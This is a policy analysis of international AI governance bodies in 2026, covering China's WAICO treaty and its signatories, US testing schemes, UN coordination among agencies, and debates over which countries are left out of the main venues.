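The US government also kept an interest in testing. In May 2026 CAISI, the US institute, signed agreements to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, adding to its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. An executive order in June then created a separate voluntary scheme, in which developers can give the government up to 30 days' access to certain frontier models before release. The Treasury and two security agencies lead that scheme, while NIST, CAISI's parent agency, has only a consultative role. Tanner and colleagues could not tell whether the scheme would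 be connected to CAISI's evaluations. If it is not, CAISI, which works with foreign institutes, may have little to do with the newest US scheme for examining models.

### From China's 2023 initiative to its 2025 plan

President Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in Beijing on 18 October 2023, and China (2025) resubmitted the text to a UN commission on science and technology two years later. The initiative gives equal weight to development and security and describes AI governance as a task for all countries. It claims an equal right for every state to develop and use AI, whatever its size or social system. It opposes "exclusive groups" and the use of technological monopolies to disrupt supply chains, a passage clearly aimed at the United States. It also supports talks within the UN framework about creating an international institution to govern AI.

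China returned to these ideas in its 13-point Global AI Governance Action Plan, released at the annual World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, three days after the White House published its own plan. The points cover subjects including digital infrastructure, open-source technology, data, energy use, common standards and help for developing countries. On safety, China proposed risk assessment, testing and sharing information about threats. It described the UN as the main channel for AI governance and supported both the scientific panel and the Dialogue, which governments were still negotiating.

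Premier Li Qiang proposed WAICO at the conference the same day, according to China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025). Xi promoted the idea again on 1 November at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in South Korea. The United States skipped the leaders' meeting, so Xi had less competition on the subject. In June 2026 the Chinese government was still inviting "all parties" to join, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026).

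According to *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026), no country had formally announced that it would be a member before the signing on 16 July 2026. The next day, Xi opened the World AI Conference in person for the first time.

### What the WAICO agreement says

Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, has described the agreement article by article. It gives WAICO four purposes:

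- developing and applying AI in a human-centric way that makes it available to all
- expanding international cooperation in an open, fair and non-discriminatory environment
- narrowing the AI divide by making technologies and services more accessible
- addressing AI's risks together and promoting safe, secure, ethical and trustworthy AI

WAICO deals only with civilian AI. Its functions include matching members that need AI products or services with members that can supply them, helping members build capacity, supporting open-source software, and aligning national strategies, governance rules and technical standards. Magliveras thinks WAICO might eventually produce binding rules that the UN would find hard to ignore. That is possible, but aligning rules is a much weaker task than making them, and the functions he lists don't include regulating companies or inspecting models.

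WAICO has two organs, a Council of all the members and a Secretariat. The Council meets in plenary every year, elects its chairperson, sets the budget and decides on applications for membership, which is open to any state. A quorum is two-thirds of the members. The Council decides by consensus if it can, and otherwise by a two-thirds majority of those present and voting. China has no veto under these rules. If there were 38 members, 26 would make a quorum, and 18 of those could outvote the other eight.

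Members pay annual contributions, which the Council sets with the help of the scale used by the Universal Postal Union, a UN agency. The scale has a special class for the least developed countries. WAICO may also charge for projects and accept money from other governments, companies and individuals, if the Council approves and the money does not distort the organisation's purposes. Members must give at least a year's notice before leaving.

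The WAICO agreement enters into force after three ratifications, while the Council of Europe's AI convention needs five. China's legislature ratified the WAICO agreement on 6 November 2026 (Xinhua, *China passes law against cross-border corruption, ratifies agreement*, 2026). Kazakov (2026) reported for the Russian outlet Vesti on 18 November that Russia's government had accepted it too. If both count, the agreement needs one more ratification.

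Such a low threshold lets WAICO start quickly, but Magliveras worried that an organisation with three members might be little more than a bilateral arrangement. The first Council will also have to adopt financial regulations and its own rules of procedure, so China and Russia could settle much of this with one other government before states with slower parliaments take their seats.

### Who joined and who did not

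According to Stan, the 29 original signatories included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, as well as ten African and 12 Asian countries. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial* (2026) lists Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and Indonesia. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the RCC, a communications body of mostly former Soviet states, adds Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan. Magliveras also lists Kenya and South Africa.

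Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). The number of founding members had reached 38 by November, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026).

The United States and the European Union did not join, and none of these accounts names India, Japan or the United Kingdom among the signatories. According to a commentary published by Ludovika, a Hungarian university, the United States stayed out because it opposes any AI regulation, and the European Union because its approach to regulation is probably incompatible with WAICO's. The first explanation is incomplete, because WAICO may never regulate anything and the United States has other reasons to avoid a Chinese-led organisation.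 The commentary also overstates European unity when it describes the wider Council of Europe area as missing. Serbia, a Council member, signed on the first day, as did Russia, which left the Council in 2022. Georgia, also a member, signed two weeks later.

### How China describes WAICO's relation to the UN

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs calls WAICO an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. WAICO is not a UN agency, though one of its functions is to promote "convergence" with the UN's work on AI governance. *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (China Economic Review, 2026), which summarises a report by the Chinese business outlet Caixin, describes the founding as a push to shape technology governance outside the UN system.

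Guterres attended the signing and called WAICO a "natural development" of China's 2023 initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). His presence helped China present the new body as a complement to the UN. But in 2023 China had supported talks within the UN about a new institution, and three years later it founded one in Shanghai with its own members, budget and staff. China still takes part in the UN processes.

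### Why build a new organisation?

China's exclusion from Western-led groups is one possible reason. It is outside the G7, the network of testing institutes and the Bletchley testing plan, and it complained about exclusive groups in 2023, a day after new American restrictions on chips. China has also looked elsewhere for testing partners. At the ITU's AI for Good summit in July 2026, a Chinese government research academy invited organisations around the world to pool their methods for evaluating foundation models, according to Tanner and colleagues.

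However, exclusion explains the language of China's 2023 initiative better than it explains WAICO, the organisation China eventually built. WAICO would be a poor substitute for the groups China does not belong to, because its listed functions do not include joint tests of frontier models and it cannot give China access to American chips. Pax Silica would be the most obvious provocation, but it began five months after Li proposed WAICO.

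There is more evidence that China wants influence among developing countries. Xi described WAICO as an answer to "the call of the Global South", and most of the known signatories are developing countries. The headquarters in Shanghai will give Chinese officials regular contact with members' governments. Chinese companies may also find it easier to sell to members that align their technical standards with China's, and the matching of supply and demand could help too. An initiative like this can also bring China credit, and Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, praised its leadership at the conference. However, China would probably have kept a veto if it had wanted only to increase its own influence.

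The third explanation is that China is supplying help that others have not. Capacity-building was governments' first priority in the UN Dialogue, but the UN still had no global AI fund to pay for it.

According to China Economic Review, Xi pledged 5,000 AI training places for developing countries over five years, cooperation centres with groups such as ASEAN, the African Union and the League of Arab States, and the use of a Chinese AI weather-warning system in 30 countries. These promises are concrete, but the training is modest. If 1,000 places a year were divided evenly among the Group of 77's more than 130 members, each would get about seven. China made the pledges itself, and they do not depend on WAICO, which has yet to show that it can provide anything more.

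The second and third explanations are hard to separate, because a country that provides useful training usually gains influence. Together they account for WAICO better than exclusion does. A good test will be whether the Council pays for projects that its poorer members propose, including ones that don't use Chinese technology.

### Working with both

So far, governments have not had to choose a side. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in late June 2026 and signed the WAICO agreement three weeks later. Kenya, if Magliveras's list is right, belongs to the network of testing institutes and has also signed up to WAICO. Brazil was a partner country at the G7 summit in France in June. A photograph in Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026) shows Brazil's minister for management and innovation in public services, Esther Dweck, taking part in the July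 ceremony in Shanghai.

This is possible partly because the two powers offer different things.

| | Pax Silica | WAICO |
|---|---|---|
| Led by | United States | China |
| Subject | Supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths | Civilian AI, including capacity-building, standards and governance |
| Legal form | Non-binding declaration | Treaty, in force after three ratifications |
| Size | 24 signatories in June 2026 | 38 signatories by November 2026 |
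| Funding | US government money for three planned agreements, worth $1 million to $50 million each | Members' annual contributions, project revenue and approved donations |

A country can take part in American supply-chain projects and send officials to China for training without breaking a promise to either. It may also gain from the rivalry, since each power has a reason to improve its offer.

Technical requirements could make this harder. The United States plans to fund a platform that records the origin of semiconductors, AI infrastructure and critical minerals so that customs can clear them faster. The platform will start with Panama's ports and customs authorities and may expand to other Pax Silica countries. WAICO's members are supposed to align their technical standards. A government that buys American chips and Chinese AI services might eventually have to run two sets of systems,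 or accept slower shipments for equipment that does not qualify. Neither Pax Silica nor WAICO has reached that stage, but Kazakhstan has joined both and would be among the first to face the problem.

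## How are the venues connected to one another?

The only link between Pax Silica and WAICO is that Kazakhstan belongs to both. Most of the other venues have closer ties, because governments at one have set up another, cited its work or had the same staff run both. But no venue has authority over the rest, and nobody decides how to divide the work among them.

### Six kinds of link

The most lasting links between venues come from meetings that commission work. The Bletchley summit lasted two days, but the Safety Report that governments commissioned there has continued through two later summits, even though their declarations said little about frontier risks.

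Venues can easily cite one another's work. In May 2024, the leaders at Seoul welcomed the US-led General Assembly resolution adopted two months earlier. This did not require anyone to act, but officials can infer from such a citation that their governments consider the two texts compatible.

ITU's *Collaboration with the United Nations System* (2026) describes joint secretariats for the Dialogue and the Panel, both made up of the same four offices. ITU and UNESCO coordinate the Dialogue's secretariat, with support from the UN's digital office, ODET, and the Secretary-General's office. ODET coordinates the Panel's secretariat, with support from the other three. Bengio also connects the Panel to the Safety Report, because he co-chairs the Panel and leads the report.

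Organisers may hold meetings back to back. The Assembly decided to hold the first Dialogue alongside ITU's AI for Good summit, so delegates could attend both on one trip to Geneva in July 2026. This saves money for small countries, but the summit has its own agenda. ITEdgeNews (2026) reported that it included the first meeting of another body, the AI for Good Global Commission, co-chaired by Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame, and Marc Benioff, head of the software company Salesforce.

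Finally, two bodies can merge their AI work, as the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI did in 2024. Global Partners Digital predicted in 2023 that some initiatives would consolidate as time and money ran short. But governments have created new venues faster than they have combined old ones.

### Which texts mention which venues

The table shows which other venues and texts governments mentioned when they set up or shaped the main processes. It leaves out earlier meetings in the same series.

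| Text | UN work mentioned | Venues outside the UN mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| G7 leaders' statement, Oct 2023 | None | OECD, Global Partnership on AI, the coming Bletchley summit |
| G7 guiding principles, Oct 2023 | Principles on business and human rights, Sustainable Development Goals | OECD, Global Partnership on AI |
| Bletchley Declaration, Nov 2023 | Sustainable Development Goals | None |
| G7 ministers' statement, Dec 2023 | UNESCO, the UN in general | OECD, Global Partnership on AI |
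| US-led draft resolution, Mar 2024 | ITU, UNESCO, the UN human rights office, Advisory Body, planned Compact | None |
| Seoul Declaration, May 2024 | US-led resolution, Advisory Body, planned Compact | G7 and the Hiroshima Friends Group, G20, OECD, Global Partnership on AI, Council of Europe |
| China-led resolution, Jul 2024 | US-led resolution, Advisory Body, planned Compact | None |
| Global Digital Compact, sections on AI and follow-up, Sep 2024 | ITU, UNESCO, the UN's development and trade bodies, Advisory Body | None |
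| Paris statement, Feb 2025 | Assembly resolutions, Compact, planned Panel and Dialogue, UNESCO, AI for Good | G7 and the Hiroshima Process, G20, OECD, Council of Europe, EU, African Union, World AI Conference |
| Resolution 79/325, Aug 2025 | Both AI resolutions of 2024, Compact, AI for Good, a working group of UN agencies | None |

Governments came to mention the UN's work on AI at the G7 and at the summits that began at Bletchley, but in the UN texts they never mention those summits, the G7 or the OECD.

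In their *Joint Statement by Group of Seven (G–7) Nations Leaders* (2023), the G7 leaders looked forward to the British summit but did not mention the UN. G7 ministers (2023) mentioned it a month later, mainly as one of the places where they could "promote our vision for advanced AI systems". At Bletchley, governments used the phrase "existing international fora and other relevant initiatives" four times in their declaration without naming any forum or initiative. China and the G7 countries all signed, and the vague phrase let them avoid an argument over which ones to list.

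The Paris statement has the longest list of other venues. In the copy published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), the signatories look forward to the World AI Conference, where China proposed WAICO five months later. They mention neither the network of safety institutes nor the Safety Report, which had come out 12 days before the summit. The network and the report were the main continuations of the Bletchley agenda, so their omission fits the summit's move away from frontier safety.

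The UN texts do not mention outside venues, probably for two reasons. The Assembly usually builds on its own documents, and resolution 79/325 formally recalls only Assembly resolutions. The Assembly also needs the agreement of many governments that had no part in the G7 or summit texts and might see citing those texts as an endorsement.

The US-led resolution shows that a sponsor can credit more venues in a speech than it can in the text. In her speech to the Assembly, Ambassador Thomas-Greenfield credited the G7, Bletchley and OECD texts. UN DESA's *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence* reports that she also described the resolution as a way to amplify the work of ITU, UNESCO and the Human Rights Council. Of these, the resolution mentions only the three UN bodies.

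### Wording that governments reused without a citation

The table understates how much the venues influenced one another, because negotiators also copied wording without saying where it came from. The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI System* calls for "reliable content authentication and provenance mechanisms", such as watermarking, where technically feasible. The US-led draft at the UN General Assembly contains the same phrase, with the same example and the same condition. Both texts also refer to AI systems' "capabilities, limitations and domains of appropriate" use, though the UN draft adds "civil" before "use". All the G7 countries sponsored the draft, so its drafters very probably consulted the G7 text.

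Wording also moved from the UN to the summits. China's General Assembly resolution of July 2024 refers to the "need and urgency to narrow the disparities and assist developing countries" in building AI capacity. The Paris statement repeats this wording, with "inequalities" in place of "disparities". It acknowledges the Assembly's resolutions as a group but does not credit this one for the wording.

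Inside the UN, reused wording helped governments agree on the Dialogue. For the Group of 77 and China, the co-facilitators added a longer entry on capacity, which came almost word for word from paragraph 61 of the Global Digital Compact, reproduced in ITU's *Objective 5. Enhance international governance of artificial intelligence*. The group therefore won more space for its priority, but the other governments accepted little they had not agreed to the year before.

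### Following one subject: the testing of advanced models

Two separate testing efforts began within days of each other in autumn 2023. The G7's code called for developers to arrange the tests, while the Bletchley testing plan also gave governments a role. The Bletchley plan contained no explanation of how it related to the G7's request.

At Seoul in May 2024, the EU and the ten governments behind the Bletchley plan built on it by announcing their ambition to form a network. Their Statement of Intent, as published by the Australian Department of Industry, acknowledges the plan by name. The larger group of ministers planned to share evaluation datasets and work together on guidelines for safety testing. The network did not include the companies' part in the Bletchley plan, so access to unreleased models remained a matter between each government and each developer.

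The network started work that November with a clear mandate. In their mission statement, its members affirmed the Statement of Intent and said they were building on it (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). At the launch, the U.S. Department of Commerce announced the results of a first joint test. But the mismatched maths scores in that test showed that the members had inherited an aim without a common method.

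The G7 effort continued at the OECD, where companies have described their testing in the Hiroshima reports since 2025. The questionnaire kept the code's request for tests, but companies answered without a shared standard for a good test. The network, which includes five G7 countries and the EU, could have helped with this. But the OECD launched its revised questionnaire in May 2026, two months before the network completed its first guide for evaluators, which was too early to ask companies whether they followed the guide. The G7 ministers' plan for talks that include the network's members was a late but useful step towards joining the two efforts.

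At the UN, testing became less prominent with each new text. In the US-led resolution of 2024, the Assembly encouraged "internationally interoperable" evaluation and testing before deployment. Resolution 79/325 does not mention testing. It lists the corresponding topic for the Dialogue as "the development of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems" and gives the network no part in the Dialogue.

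Governments also dropped a phrase that could have connected the network to the Panel. In the Compact, they wanted the Panel to draw on "existing national, regional and international initiatives and research networks", but in Resolution 79/325 they asked it only to synthesise existing research. The Panel can still use the network's published results, and its first report drew on the Safety Report without a special instruction to do so.

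The Dialogue first met in the month the network finished its guide, but none of the four areas of agreement the Dialogue's co-chairs later identified was about testing. By then governments had taken the general aim of safe AI from Bletchley to a meeting open to every country, but the network's ten members still had most of the practical knowledge.

### No one assigns the work

At the Paris summit, the signatories promised to "align on-going governance efforts, ensuring complementarity and avoiding duplication", but did not say who would do this. A G7 presidency, a summit host and the UN Secretary-General each answer to a different group of governments, and none of them can order the others not to work on a subject.

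Between May and July 2026, the OECD added questions about AI agents to its questionnaire, the network decided to make agents a focus of future guidance, and ITU announced a group to develop frameworks for agents' digital identity. These projects do not duplicate one another, because a company's public report, a testing method and a way to identify an agent online have different uses. But if two of the bodies had chosen the same task, or if all of them had missed an important one, no higher authority would have been responsible for correcting it.

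Governments that belong to several venues can do some of this themselves. Japan, for example, is in the G7, the OECD and the network, and could ask for the same definitions in each. This depends on officials in different ministries talking to one another, and it works less well for countries that belong only to the UN.

### Coordination inside the UN

The UN has more formal arrangements, but they are weak. The Chief Executives Board for Coordination (CEB) brings together the heads of UN organisations. In October 2020 its programme committee created an Inter-Agency Working Group on AI under ITU and UNESCO. CEB's *HLCP Inter-Agency Working Group on Artificial Intelligence (2020-2025)* lists the group's four tasks:

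- exchanging information within the UN
- strengthening the UN's own capacity
- contributing to existing efforts
- helping agencies to cooperate on capacity-building for governments

These are all forms of assistance, and none involves dividing subjects among agencies, approving their plans or moving money between them. The group's main products were ten ethical principles for the UN's own use of AI, a paper on how existing UN institutions could help govern AI, and an online directory of more than 700 AI projects.

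In an August 2025 resolution, the Assembly asked the Secretary-General to support the Panel and the Dialogue by using the capacities of UN bodies, including those of this working group. The committee's chair had already said that the group's mandate would not continue past the committee's next session, because such groups are temporary and exist for internal coordination. The committee ended the mandate in October, only weeks after the resolution (CEB, 2026).

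ITU and UNESCO proposed continuing the group as an independent mechanism outside the committee, and the members strongly supported this. They left its terms of reference and governance for later consultations. ITU's *UN Inter-Agency Working Group on AI* describes the result as a "stable institutional coordination mechanism" with more than 50 UN bodies as members and ITU and UNESCO as its secretariat. The change resolved the expiring mandate, but the group may find it harder to settle disputes between its members now that it no longer reports to the committee.

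More than one UN body has a coordinating role that covers AI. The UN's digital office, ODET, calls itself the "system-wide focal point for digital and emerging technologies". ITU provides the permanent secretariat for the UN Group on the Information Society, a 31-member body that ITU describes as the UN's mechanism for coordinating policy and programmes on digital matters. AI falls under all of these descriptions, so a government looking for the UN office in charge of AI could reasonably choose any of these bodies.

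### Rivalry among UN agencies

In his article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Oweke, the former negotiator for developing countries, attributes some of this overlap to UN bodies' conflicting mandates on AI and to shrinking donations, which give them a reason to compete. He writes that they fight over mandates, lobby governments to strengthen their own role at another agency's expense, and give advice based on self-serving readings of the rules. He says this behaviour was one reason governments wanted to limit the UN's role in the Panel.

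He took part in the negotiations, so he was well placed to see this, but he also represented one side. Other documents are consistent with his account but don't prove it. In its April 2026 report, ITU told its member governments that it had worked to have its role reflected in UN resolutions, including by giving governments data and references. Its New York office monitors new texts to keep UN processes in line with ITU's mandate. This may be ordinary work for a technical agency, but an agency defending its territory would do the same.

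The same report promotes a new scheme, led by ITU and the UN Development Programme, that lends specialists from UN agencies to UN teams in individual countries. ITU presents it as a way to prevent "duplicative mandates within the Secretariat", the part of the UN that includes ODET. The passage does not mention ODET, but the argument would favour established agencies over a new office. The joint secretariats look like a compromise, since ODET leads on the Panel and the agencies lead on the Dialogue.

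A stronger coordinator would face a legal and political obstacle because agencies such as ITU and UNESCO have their own member governments, budgets and governing bodies. When governments discussed UN coordination in 2025, one delegation insisted that agencies should not have to accept system-wide approaches without their governing bodies' consent (United Nations, 2025). Resolution 79/325 preserves this independence and only "encourages" agencies to take the Panel's and the Dialogue's work into account, within their existing mandates and resources.

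In March 2026 the General Assembly adopted a resolution on how it creates and reviews mandates across the UN, partly to avoid unnecessary duplication. The resolution applies to every subject, so it could eventually reduce duplication in AI work. ITU reports that the discussions also stressed respect for the agencies' different mandates, governing structures and funding. These differences are much of the reason the overlap is hard to remove.

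## Do so many venues leave countries out or hinder cooperation?

Critics of this crowded system say that most countries have no part in the venues that matter, that the venues coordinate badly, and that governments do not carry out what they promise. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI made all three criticisms in its final report of September 2024. It found that seven of the UN's 193 member states belonged to all seven initiatives in its sample, while 118 belonged to none.

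### How the Advisory Body counted

The sample consists of seven initiatives outside the UN:

- the OECD AI Principles (2019)
- the G20 AI principles (2019)
- a ministerial declaration by the Global Partnership on AI (2022)
- the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention (2022–2024)
- a G7 ministers' statement (2023)
- the Bletchley Declaration (2023)
- the Seoul Ministerial Statement (2024)

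A country counted only if its own government had endorsed the text or, for the convention, had taken part in drafting it. Belonging to the European Union or the African Union was not enough.

| Initiatives joined | Number of countries |
|---|---|
| 7 | 7 |
| 6 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 7 |
| 3 | 10 |
| 2 | 23 |
| 1 | 21 |
| 0 | 118 |

The G7 countries belonged to the most initiatives. Only 21 countries belonged to four or more, while 139, or 72% of the UN's members, belonged to one or none. Membership varied just as much by region.

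| UN regional group | Countries in none of the seven | Countries in the group |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 48 | 54 |
| Asia and the Pacific | 44 | 54 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 25 | 33 |
| Eastern Europe | 1 | 23 |
| Western Europe and others | 0 | 29 |

### How the sample affects the result

The first figure was almost inevitable, because only G7 members can sign a G7 statement and no other country could have belonged to all seven initiatives. Without that statement, nine countries would have belonged to all six remaining initiatives, since the two that belonged to six must have been missing only the G7 one.

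The figure of 118 would have changed little if the Advisory Body had added another initiative from outside the UN. Including the Hiroshima Friends Group, for example, would have lowered it by only a few countries, such as Laos and Thailand.

The Advisory Body's count of countries that are party to no AI governance initiative left out UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics and the General Assembly's two AI resolutions of 2024. The Assembly adopted both resolutions without a vote, so on a generous reading every member state is a party to them and the count would fall to zero. A stricter rule would treat only co-sponsors as parties, but the China-led resolution had 143 of those, so the count would still be at most 50.

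The Advisory Body said it was measuring only initiatives outside the UN. The report's press release, the United Nations' *UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence Releases Proposals* (2024), gives both figures but does not mention this limit. A reader could easily conclude that 118 countries had taken no part in any international work on AI.

The sample also makes Europe look especially well represented. All 46 members of the Council of Europe joined the talks on its convention, so even a small European state with no other involvement scored one. The only Eastern European country at zero is almost certainly Belarus, since all the others belong to the Council of Europe or, in Russia's case, the G20. The sample excluded the African Union's AI strategy because it covers a single region, but included the convention, presumably because countries such as Japan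 and Argentina had joined the talks.

Several of the initiatives also share origins. The G20 principles draw on the OECD's, and the Bletchley and Seoul texts come from the same summit series. A country outside these groups could therefore miss several initiatives at once, which makes the gap between the top and bottom of the table look wider than it would if the seven initiatives were unrelated.

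### Where eight countries stand in late 2026

The next table covers eight countries and six venues or texts outside the UN, including two that did not exist in 2024. All eight countries can also take part in the UN's Global Dialogue.

| Country | G7 | Bletchley Declaration | Hiroshima Friends Group | Network of testing institutes | WAICO | Pax Silica |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
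| United Kingdom | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Singapore | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Kenya | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| India | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| China | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Brazil | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Barbados | No | No | No | No | No | No |

The Friends Group column uses the 57 countries and the European Union listed in *Latest Update on the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group and Partners' Community* (2025), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. The WAICO column uses the 37 signatories listed in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), from SESEC, a European standards project in China. Eight more members had joined the Friends Group by March 2026, and one more had joined WAICO by November, so a "no" in either column may be out of date. The Pax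 Silica members come from The Asset's *Five ASEAN countries join China led AI group*.

At least six of the eight have also endorsed the latest summit text, the New Delhi Declaration. The Week lists the United States, China, the United Kingdom and Brazil among the endorsers, and the US-ASEAN Business Council's *Southeast Asian Countries Advance International AI Collaboration and Adoption* (2026) adds Singapore. The sixth is India, which hosted the summit.

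Income and region explain only part of the pattern. Kenya belongs to as many of the six venues as Singapore does, and it is the only one of the eight countries in both the testing network and WAICO. Brazil has a much larger economy than Kenya but belongs to only two venues, the same number as China.

### Which of the 2024 gaps have closed

WAICO has brought in more countries that had belonged to none of the initiatives in the Advisory Body's sample than any other standing body has. They made up 28 of its 37 signatories in August 2026. The other nine were already in the G20 (Brazil, China, Indonesia, Russia and South Africa), the Council of Europe talks (Georgia and Serbia), the Global Partnership on AI (Senegal) or the Bletchley process (Kenya). Four more countries that had belonged to none of the initiatives are in other groups, Thailand in the Friends Group and El Salvador, Panama and Qatar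 in Pax Silica.

That makes 32 of the 118, and leaves 86 countries outside all the standing groups. At least a dozen of the 87 countries that endorsed the New Delhi Declaration must have come from the group at zero, since only 75 countries scored anything in 2024. But endorsing a summit text does not bring a country into any continuing work.

WAICO's contribution is also uncertain, since most of its signatories have yet to ratify the agreement. Small island states remain especially rare on the WAICO and Friends Group lists. Dominica is the only small Caribbean country on either list, and neither includes a Pacific island developing state.

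The UN has closed two other gaps. In 2024 no regular meeting on AI governance was open to every government, but the Dialogue now is. The UN's scientific panel, which has eight African members, addresses the Advisory Body's complaint that scientific assessments left out much of the world.

Testing has changed much less, since the network of institutes still has only its ten original members. Countries differ even more in their ability to respond to problems. According to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026), the UN technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, cited World Bank figures showing 500 incident response teams in high-income countries and six in low-income ones. Joining another venue would not by itself give a country such a team.

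Global South participation looks more encouraging when measured by AI policies instead of memberships. *Governance Gaps* (2025), by the Brazilian think tank Igarapé Institute, lists 734 AI laws, strategies, guidelines and voluntary commitments. The Global South's share of new ones rose from 20% in 2017 to 38% in 2024, or from roughly 10 to 29 a year. The institute warns that its counts may be incomplete because some countries publish less about their policies than others. Even so, a government can evidently write its own AI policy without a seat in the main international groups.

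### Signing is different from taking part

The Advisory Body's count and the eight-country table give every member equal weight, although some do far more than others. In the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group's 2026 action plan, public bodies from only four of the group's 66 members are named as project leaders: Japan, Singapore, Thailand and Egypt. Singapore, for example, is to lead a session on the risks of AI agents, and Thailand is to host a workshop where Southeast Asian officials test an OECD policy toolkit. Companies and other organisations lead most of the other projects. Kenya and India are members but lead no projects in the plan.

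A country can also contribute without signing. China, for example, is outside the testing network but nominated an adviser to the International AI Safety Report. The UK government's *International scientific report on advanced AI safety expert advisory panel members* names him as Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Australia had signed at Bletchley but was still "awaiting nomination" on the same early list.

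A count of memberships would rank the Caribbean states of Barbados and Saint Kitts and Nevis far below countries that signed several declarations and did nothing afterwards. Barbados is the clearest case. It belongs to none of the six groups in the table, yet its prime minister, Mia Mottley, hosted the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety with Guterres on 23 November 2026. Saint Kitts and Nevis co-chairs the next UN Dialogue.

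However, hosting a meeting gives a country brief influence over the agenda, but does not give its officials access to test results or early drafts of a code. Membership still matters for that access, and the Advisory Body was right to worry about which countries have it. It noted that major initiatives had paid little attention to some excluded regions' priorities, including computing power, training data and the use of AI in war.

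### Do the venues work against one another?

The Advisory Body also warned that separate initiatives could split the world into "disconnected and incompatible" systems of rules. It found no global mechanism for coordinating standards organisations, research projects or capacity-building programmes. The main standards bodies had published 117 AI standards by June 2024, up from three in 2018, but had not agreed on definitions of terms such as "fairness", "safety" and "transparency".

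It described a similar problem inside the UN. It listed 27 existing instruments that may apply to AI, 23 of them binding, and 29 documents specifically about AI, none binding. UN agencies also deal with different parts of each government. UNESCO's usual contacts are in education, science and culture ministries, ITU's in communications ministries, and the International Labour Organization's in labour ministries. A government can therefore take different positions in different agencies without intending to.

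The problems documented so far, such as the overlap between the two scientific assessments, are much smaller than the ones the Advisory Body warned about.

Conflict between the venues' rules is still mostly a predicted problem, because almost all of their texts are non-binding and so can hardly impose contradictory duties. The risk would grow if WAICO's members adopted common technical standards that differed from European or US ones, but they have not yet done so.

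At the first Dialogue, participants held a session called "Dialogue of Dialogues" on how different forums complement one another. The Association for Progressive Communications' *APC's keynote address at the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) records the session's title and date. Legal scholars writing in EJIL: Talk! see the Dialogue as a place to compare the approaches of the G7, the G20 and the OECD and perhaps make them work together. Comparing them is useful, but the Dialogue cannot require any of these bodies to change its approach.

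### Is the number of venues to blame for unkept promises?

The Advisory Body's third complaint was that too few commitments lead to action, and its most concrete example was funding. It estimated that poorer countries needed $350 million to $1 billion a year in help with AI, including in-kind contributions from companies. The upper figure was less than 1% of estimated private investment in AI in 2023. The digital programme of an existing UN development fund had paid for only one project, worth $250,000.

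Since then, governments have mostly kept promises to meet, to study a subject or to publish something. They have done worse on anything that would cost money or restrict a company, such as a global AI fund or the risk thresholds they discussed at Seoul.

The number of venues probably does not explain this. In the Igarapé Institute's database, only 24 of the 734 initiatives are binding laws or agreements, and most of the others come from national governments that had no rival venue. Governments and companies generally prefer voluntary measures for AI. Merging several venues would save some travel and staff time, but it would not make a government more willing to pay for a fund or stop a company from releasing a model.

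More venues may still make weak follow-up harder to notice. When a summit drops a promise, officials can point to a newer one made elsewhere. This risk is plausible, but nobody has shown that a government joined a new venue to hide weak follow-up.

### Kerry's case for small groups and many centres

Cameron Kerry (2024), a fellow at the Brookings Institution, challenged the Advisory Body's argument in *The good, the not-so-good, and the ugly of the UN's blueprint*. He was responding on 29 August 2024 to a draft that had leaked in July. He supported a strong UN role in spreading access to AI and building capacity, but opposed giving the UN a broad role in AI policy on top of bodies that were already doing the work.

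He thought it natural that G7 countries took part in all the processes. AI had advanced furthest there, so their governments had the most urgent reasons to act and the resources to do so. A small group with similar views could also agree faster, and on more specific measures, than 193 governments with very different interests.

Kerry's second argument was that a system with many centres of decision-making, and no single one in charge, is resilient. He called this "polycentric governance", a term he borrowed from Elinor Ostrom, an economist who studied how communities manage shared resources. If one centre fails, others can continue, and a good idea can spread from one to the next. His example was the G7 code, which grew out of a Japanese project, talks between the United States and the EU, and commitments that the White House had obtained from AI companies.

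He also argued that counting signatures missed indirect participation. The EU takes part in the G7, and G7 hosts invite leaders from the African Union and from countries outside the group. To show how wide the networks were, he named 19 countries from the Global South that belonged to the OECD, the Global Partnership on AI, the Friends Group or the Bletchley process.

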